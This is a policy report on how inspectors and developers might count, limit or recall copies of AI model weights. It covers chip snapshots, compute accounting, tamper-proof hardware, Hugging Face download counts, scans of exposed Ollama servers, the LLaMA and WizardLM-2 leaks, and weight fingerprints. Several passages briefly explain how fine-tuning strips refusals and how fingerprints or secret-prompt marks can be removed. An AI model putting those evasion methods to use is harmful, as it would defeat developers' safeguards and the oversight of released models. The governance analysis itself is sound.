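An upper limit of 800 copies does little to check a company's claim that it has 40. For a tighter estimate, inspectors need to know what is in the chips' memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each AI chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep records of their training runs to explain the snapshots, and governments would monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

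Shavit wanted to detect forbidden training runs, but inspectors could use similar snapshots to estimate how many copies are loaded. Suppose they examine a random 100 of the 10,000 accelerators, all recorded at the same moment, and find parts of the one-terabyte model on 40 of them. Their best estimate would be that 4,000 accelerators hold parts of it, or about 310 copies at 13 accelerators per copy. The usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 230 to 380 copies. A larger sample would narrow that range.

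This method works only if the company can't switch off the snapshots or feed them false data, and only for chips on the inspectors' list. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices, so a small quantised model on gaming hardware would go undetected. The snapshots also don't show what is stored on disks. Shavit's design depends on others solving a list of technical problems. Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still found unsolved problems in verification by the chips themselves. They warn that states may have to replace chips whose security is too weak.

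### Accounting for time and traffic

Another approach is to account for what the chips have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which the operator keeps a register of every chip's work. Inspectors re-run a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust, then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. Hardware attached to the chips could also sign receipts for the work, so that inspectors wouldn't have to trust the operator's register.

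Suppose 10,000 accelerators run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can confirm the declared use of 7 million. The unconfirmed 200,000 chip-hours could have kept 278 accelerators busy all month, enough to run 21 undeclared copies of the one-terabyte model. They could also have kept all 10,000 accelerators busy for 20 hours, enough to run up to 769 undeclared copies at once. Monthly accounting therefore limits how much work hidden copies can do, but only loosely limits how many there are. To limit the number more tightly, inspectors would have to account for the accelerators' use hour by hour.

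The method also needs an independent figure for the total. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing measurements of power use and other physical signals with the levels expected from the declared work. They say the necessary trusted data centres and models of power use still have to be built. Re-running AI work exactly is also difficult because of rounding differences, which complicate checks for hidden data in replies too.

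Inspectors can also monitor a data centre's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, hashing and timestamping all data that enter or leave. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that its declared work matches the hashes. An undeclared transfer of weights would leave hashes that none of the declared work could explain. The method can't detect a disk carried out of the building, and the paper explicitly leaves undeclared computers to other methods.

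A cruder measure may be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside, so that they can answer users but would be impractical to use in a large training run. The arrangement also limits copies, since a group with 80 gigabytes per chip can hold at most ten copies of a one-terabyte model. At the earlier limit of 10 gigabytes a day, loading a new model of that size would take 100 days, so inspectors who had watched the first loading would know for some time which models could be there. The operator would need their permission for every update, which could be a serious burden for a company that replaces its models every few months. According to the paper, the technique needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's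 code, although inspectors would need physical access.

### Hardware that keeps the weights in

The proposal that could set the tightest limit on copies is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt weights before they leave so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and may also destroy the chip.

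With such devices, an agreement could limit copies directly. If a model needs 13 chips and the rules allow only 520 named devices to decrypt it, at most 40 copies can be loaded. The devices could combine their signed reports into one statement, such as "no more than 40 copies are running", without disclosing the weights or users' queries. People could still copy the encrypted files, but could run them only on the named devices. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a device should stop working unless it receives regular updates, for instance every three months. An agreement could use this slow form of lease to withdraw a model from devices that inspectors can't reach.

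Like a count based on the key log, the limit holds only if no unencrypted weights exist elsewhere, so the scheme can't limit copies of a model whose weights are public. The enclosures also have to withstand a government that owns the building they are in, which requires far more protection than today's trusted execution environments are designed to provide. All parties also have to trust the factories, so Petrie and colleagues want an open design and a monitored supply chain.

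Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and classed on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as plausible but without a working prototype. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that schedule, if work had started in April 2026, the devices would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

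Ansari finds that, in general, the mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature. Several simpler ones already work, such as cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of electricity use. They can help find AI data centres, but they can't show which weights a chip has loaded, let alone how many copies there are. The paper also argues for a more modest standard than Petrie and colleagues set, suggesting that, as in nuclear inspections, it might be enough for tampering to leave visible evidence, even if the hardware can't prevent it. This seems too weak for copies of weights, because inspectors who find a broken seal learn that a copy may have got out, but the seal doesn't help them get it back.

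Software controls on models in use are closer to deployment. *Beyond Training* rates 20 of them and finds that 15 rest on technology that major providers already sell or use. But it rates none as adequate against a government that has strong technical resources and runs the model itself. The ratings are one person's judgement; a second person checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The main conclusion is still plausible, because such a government controls the computers the software runs on.

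### Asking the people who know

None of these devices can detect a copy stored on a disk in a cupboard, but people who work at the company might know about it. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could work without the others: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the connections, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. The last three could draw on what employees know. If a state gets past one layer, another may still catch it.

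The scheme targets the use of thousands of chips for several months, a reasonable threshold for large training runs and mass deployment. But a hidden copy of a one-terabyte model needs only two nodes, so it could run far below that threshold. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until the research makes substantial progress.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, and governments have used both before. How well they work depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Hiding thousands of chips for months involves engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but one person with access to the weights and a disk can hide a copy of the model alone.

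## What can be known and controlled once weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them to machines that the developer doesn't manage and inspectors don't know about. A register, key log or quota then covers only the developer's own copies, and the European code's security duties end. Anyone estimating how many copies exist has to rely on indirect figures, mainly the numbers of downloads, published derivatives and computers that answer when a stranger connects to them.

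### What a download count measures

Most public models are on Hugging Face, a file-sharing website that hosts more than 2 million models. A large model's weights may fill dozens of files. To avoid counting each file as a separate download, the site counts only requests for certain files, usually a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for such a file counts, including requests that retrieve only the file's details.

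Hugging Face's download counts overstate the number of copies because programs contact the site even when they already have the model. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the site's download library checks for a newer version each time a program loads a file through it, unless the user has turned on offline mode. A server that restarts every day can therefore add about 365 downloads a year while storing only one copy.

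Download counts miss some copies of a model. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that a repository can show no downloads if it has no settings file, or if users' programs fetch the weights without that file. Copies that people make from their own files don't go through the site, so they aren't counted either.

| What happens | Downloads counted | New sets of weights |
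|---|---|---|
| A user fetches a model for the first time | At least 1 | 1 |
| Someone fetches only the settings file | At least 1 | 0 |
| A server that has the model restarts 30 times | About 30 | 0 |
| The same server restarts 30 times in offline mode | 0 | 0 |
| A program fetches the weights without the settings file | 0 | 1 |
| A company downloads a model to one node and copies it to 199 others | At least 1 | 200 |
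| A user fetches a whole repository with eight quantised versions | 8 | 8 |

The last row assumes that the versions are in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file usually contains a whole model. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file and calls the result double counting, but the user ends up with eight usable sets of weights.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one internet (IP) address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. Its *Publisher Analytics* warns that model download figures are not deduplicated by user. Some paying publishers can buy logs of individual requests, with hashes in place of account names and IP addresses, and count the different downloaders themselves. The count would still be inexact for downloads made without an account,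 because an office that shares one address looks like one downloader and a laptop that moves between networks looks like several.

Even the published download totals aren't stable. In June 2026, a user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the all-time download count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days. The counts for two other models fell by 3.6% and 8.6%. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue but didn't give a cause.

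The best historical figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal data. They counted 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, allowing at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Under this rule, a system that downloads a model again at each daily restart still counts every day. The researchers found that old models had implausibly high figures because automatic software kept loading them. For example, the serving program vLLM fetches a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests.

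Some comparisons include only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This is sensible for measuring popularity but less useful for counting copies, because it omits later downloads, which are just as complete. Download counts can show that one recent model is much more popular than another, but they can't be converted into a number of copies because the errors go in both directions and nobody knows how large they are.

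### Families of derivatives

The count for one repository also leaves out derivatives that other people have published. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used them to draw family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, and the remaining 128 models descend from those two.

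If IBM deleted its repository, the 146 derivatives would stay online, and most of them can probably do much of what the base model can. Anyone who had downloaded the base model could also upload it again.

Many people do not download models from the original developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen, the model series of the Chinese company Alibaba. People who download from intermediaries could easily miss a warning posted on the original developer's page.

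Family trees are incomplete because a derivative appears only if its uploader published it and named its parent. A company's private fine-tuned version, for example, doesn't appear. Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' descriptions contain phrases such as "automatically generated".

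The records can also overcount links. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 dataset of about the same size, with 3.02 million links between parents and derivatives. That is more than one link per model. Since merges of several parents are rare, the records probably list many links twice.

Many of the listed models are hardly used. Of the 1.88 million models on the site when Longpre and colleagues collected their data, fewer than half passed their threshold of 200 downloads, and those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Family trees are most useful for finding the derivatives that a withdrawal should cover, but they give little idea of how many copies of each derivative exist.

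### Computers that answer strangers

An internet scan can find some of the machines that run these models. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys had found about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. A little over 30% of the computers were in China. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. A scanner can then connect and retrieve a list of the computer's models.

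*Silent Brothers*, a report by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, lists 175,108 hosts and 7.23 million observations over 293 days. The number of hosts reachable on any one day must have been much lower. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The 23,000 figure is a better guide than the total to how many hosts stayed in regular use.

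One host can also store several models. The average number of models per observation rose from three to four during the year, and the persistent hosts supplied most of the observations, so they probably stored roughly 70,000 to 90,000 sets of weights between them. Fewer were loaded at any moment. SentinelLABS describes a group of 5,000 capable hosts that were reachable 87% of the time and ran 1.8 models on average, which comes to roughly 7,800 loaded copies (5,000 × 0.87 × 1.8). These totals cover all models. For particular families, 40,694 hosts had both a Llama model and a Qwen2 model at some point, so each of these families had at least about that many stored copies over the period. Of the quantisation formats the scan recorded, 72% used four bits per weight, so most copies were probably smaller than the originals and wouldn't match their hashes.

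Scans give only a lower bound. The real numbers could be far higher, but nobody knows by how much. Scans miss computers that keep Ollama's default setting, sit behind a firewall or use other software. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) cites a separate study that found 320,102 reachable services across 15 serving programs. A company with 200 replicas behind one public address might appear in a scan as one host, or not at all.

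The lower bound may be too high, because scans can overcount. A scan that identifies hosts by their internet addresses can count a home computer twice if the provider changes its address. Some hosts may also be fakes. InferD, for example, is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders so that researchers can record what they do. It imitates Ollama and other AI services but contains no model and answers every request from prepared text. A scanner that requested a list of models would get a plausible answer and count copies that don't exist.

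Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD, a fake Ollama server, on one machine for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Nearly two thirds of the requests were for the list of models or the front page. The models named in requests were usually versions of Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen, and most of these were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The researchers warn that a fake Ollama server attracts tools that already expect small models, and they make no claims about the wider internet.

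These results show what strangers look for on exposed machines, not how many copies are running. They also point to another source of unplanned copies, because some strangers sent the decoy commands to download a particular model. On a real host with enough disk space, such a command could store a copy that the host's owner never ordered.

### Two attempts to take a model back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave the files to researchers who applied individually, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. At two bytes per weight, the four models together take up only about 235 gigabytes.

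Meta asked websites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, to remove copies of the leaked weights and links to them. That made the files harder to find but did not affect people who already had them. By the middle of March, a programmer had published llama.cpp, software that could run a quantised version on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned the smallest model into a chatbot called Alpaca. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration, but its training data and code stayed online, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the fine-tuning. Other researchers tried to respect Meta's licence by publishing only the difference between their weights and the originals, but anyone with a leaked copy could add this difference to the originals to get the new model.

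In the second case, researchers at Microsoft published two versions of a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024. They removed the files about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten a toxicity test the company required before release. By then other people had downloaded both versions, which they uploaded again under their own accounts. Commercial hosts later offered the larger version to customers. The model's licence, Apache 2.0, irrevocably allows anyone to redistribute the files, so Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting.

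The larger version has 141 billion weights, or 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 38 minutes, so a day was ample time. Microsoft had also announced a third version with 70 billion weights but never uploaded it, so that was the only version it managed to keep from the public.

The outcome was much the same under Meta's restrictive licence and Microsoft's permissive one. Removing the official files after a release seems to slow new downloads without recalling earlier ones. No one knows how many copies remain in either case.

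### Closed models on users' devices

A developer has more control if its own software manages the copies. Google's Chrome browser can download Gemini Nano, a small closed model, and run it on the user's computer, so the weights are on a great many disks outside Google's data centres. Chrome downloads the model when a feature needs it, replaces it when Google issues a new version and deletes it if the disk gets too full. Google can use the same mechanism to withdraw a faulty version from most users without any action on their part.

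With ordinary downloads from Hugging Face, old files stay on the user's machine unless somebody deletes them. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* says that on some machines, especially Windows ones, a user who downloads several versions of a repository may download the same file several times.

An updater can't reach every copy. A computer that is switched off or offline keeps its old model until it reconnects, and a user can copy the weights file to another folder, where Chrome won't find it. This hardly matters if the model just gives bad answers, because few users would bother to save it, but if the model is dangerous, those few would be the main concern.

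### Controls that depend on the recipient

Several proposals aim to keep some control when weights leave the developer's machines. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through an API, watches for problems, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious appears for long enough. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can withdraw the model completely. A staged release would have given Microsoft time to run the test it missed. LLaMA's release gave less control because even the first group of users received the weights.

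A staged release that starts on the developer's servers can't show everything that will happen once the weights are public. Filters and monitoring on those servers can block dangerous requests, but they don't come with the downloaded files. Users can also fine-tune the weights to remove the model's habit of refusing such requests, so the developer has to try the same fine-tuning before publishing them. After publication, a staged release gives the developer no further control.

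Licence terms can ban certain uses and require anyone who passes a model on to pass on the terms too, as Google's licence for its Gemma models does. However, Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Gemma carry a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Across 320,065 links between parent models and their derivatives, the licence changed in 15% of cases, mostly to less restrictive terms.

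Some of those changes may be legitimate, and a wrong label probably doesn't cancel the original terms, but a later user who reads only the label won't know what those terms are. Fine-tuning a model doesn't legally remove its licence, but it does make the model harder to recognise. Enforcing a licence also requires knowing whom to sue, and SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method. Licences mostly influence companies with a reputation and assets to protect.

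### Tracing a leak with fingerprints

A developer that gives weights to a limited group can mark each recipient's copy differently, as already described for an operator's own locations. Suppose it sends a model to 1,000 researchers. It chooses a million of the weights and, for each researcher, draws a secret pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each chosen weight. It then raises or lowers each of those weights in the researcher's copy by 0.0002, according to its sign. If the weights are typically around 0.02, this changes a tiny fraction of them by about 1%, which should hardly affect the model's answers.

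When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights and compares the remainder with each researcher's pattern:

score = (d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ) / (τ × √n)

Here d is the difference at each chosen weight, s is the +1 or −1 in the researcher's pattern, n is the number of chosen weights and τ is the typical size of the differences. Innocent researchers' scores scatter around 0 and very rarely exceed 6. If the leaker has fine-tuned the model and moved the weights by about 0.002 in unrelated directions, ten times as much as the mark, the leaker's score is still about 0.0002 × 1,000 / 0.002 = 100. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 adds a typical error of 0.003, and rounding alone would leave a score of about 67. The pattern is still detectable because its million tiny changes add up, while random errors mostly cancel out.

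Deliberate removal is more effective. Two researchers who compare their copies will find that about half of the marked weights differ. Twenty researchers would find all but about two of the million marked weights, and could overwrite them with random values with little harm to the model. The developer can make this harder by spreading the pattern over all the weights. Someone can also reorder the units within a layer, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers, so the developer has to undo the reordering before comparing weights. A different model trained on the leaked model's answers won't carry this kind of mark at all.

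With a fingerprint in each copy, Meta might have been able to tell whose files had leaked in 2023, but not whether that person had posted them or been hacked. Fingerprints wouldn't have stopped the torrent. Individual fingerprints are impractical for a fully public release. The website would have to identify every downloader and produce a separate version of the files for each, and users could no longer check their files against a published hash.

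### Weights that need permission

OML ("open, monetizable and loyal"), a 2024 proposal, aims to go beyond tracing with a model format that anyone can download but that works properly only with the owner's permission. In the ideal version, each request would need a code from the owner, and the model would give poor answers without it.

However, the user holds everything needed to calculate a good answer. If the check is part of the weights, further training may remove it, just as it can remove refusals. Ansari points out more generally that fine-tuning defeats controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Keeping the weights encrypted inside trusted hardware would be a stronger control, but the model would then run only on approved machines and would no longer be open in the usual sense.

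OML 1.0, the first practical version, only detects unauthorised use after it happens. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret prompts. If a company seems to be offering the model without permission, the owner sends it some of these prompts and checks the replies. Suppose fine-tuning has erased 70% of the secret answers and the owner tries 20 prompts. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, assuming each answer is erased independently.

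Testing a model with secret prompts fails if fine-tuning has erased all the secret answers, or if the company hosting the model recognises the prompts and blocks them. The test also works only if outsiders can query the model, so it can't find private copies. Secret prompts are therefore a reasonable way to enforce payment by commercial hosts, but they do little to limit the number of copies.

### Whether to publish at all

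None of these controls can recall public weights, so much of the policy debate is about whether to release them. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published a report on this question. Its section on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, assesses three approaches: restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness.

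Supporters of restriction argue that it keeps the most harmful capabilities away from people who would misuse them. NTIA gives the example of models trained on biological data, which might help someone design or produce a weapon. Limits could also make it harder for rival states to build on American models. The two withdrawals strengthen the argument for restriction because they suggest that a developer who discovers a danger after publication can do little about it.

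Restricting access to weights has substantial drawbacks, however. Outside researchers need weights to study how models work and find their flaws, and small companies use them to build products they couldn't afford to develop otherwise. NTIA warns that strict rules might push investment and skilled people abroad. Such rules would also achieve little if developers in other countries published comparable models. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers publishing weights, as some courts have found it covers open-source software, though other lawyers dispute this.

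The rules could also miss existing harms. People already make sexual images of children with models well below 10 billion weights, NTIA's threshold for a "dual-use" model, so a restriction on large models wouldn't cover the ones they use. The case for restriction is strongest for a model that would give many people a seriously dangerous ability they can't get from existing open models, and much weaker for one that only matches what is already public.

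NTIA recommended the middle course, in which the government monitors the risks and prepares to act if they grow. It acknowledged that this would be expensive and that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive and expose companies' secrets. The monitoring covers what models can do and how people misuse them, and doesn't require counting copies.

Tracking the copies themselves would be much more intrusive, because they are on private computers. Software on each machine would have to report which models its owner stores or runs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model directly affects users' privacy. On home computers, this could mean watching what people write in private. Tracking probably wouldn't work well either, because the programs that run these models are mostly open source. Anyone who wanted to hide a copy could delete the reporting function, so the count would mainly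 cover people with no reason to avoid it.

A warning system would need far less information, because it would not require a list of who has a copy. Hugging Face's library already contacts the site when a program loads a model, and the reply could include a notice that the developer has withdrawn the model or found a serious flaw. Users could then decide what to do. The notice would not reach computers that work offline, and it would help with derivatives only if their uploaders had named the parent model.
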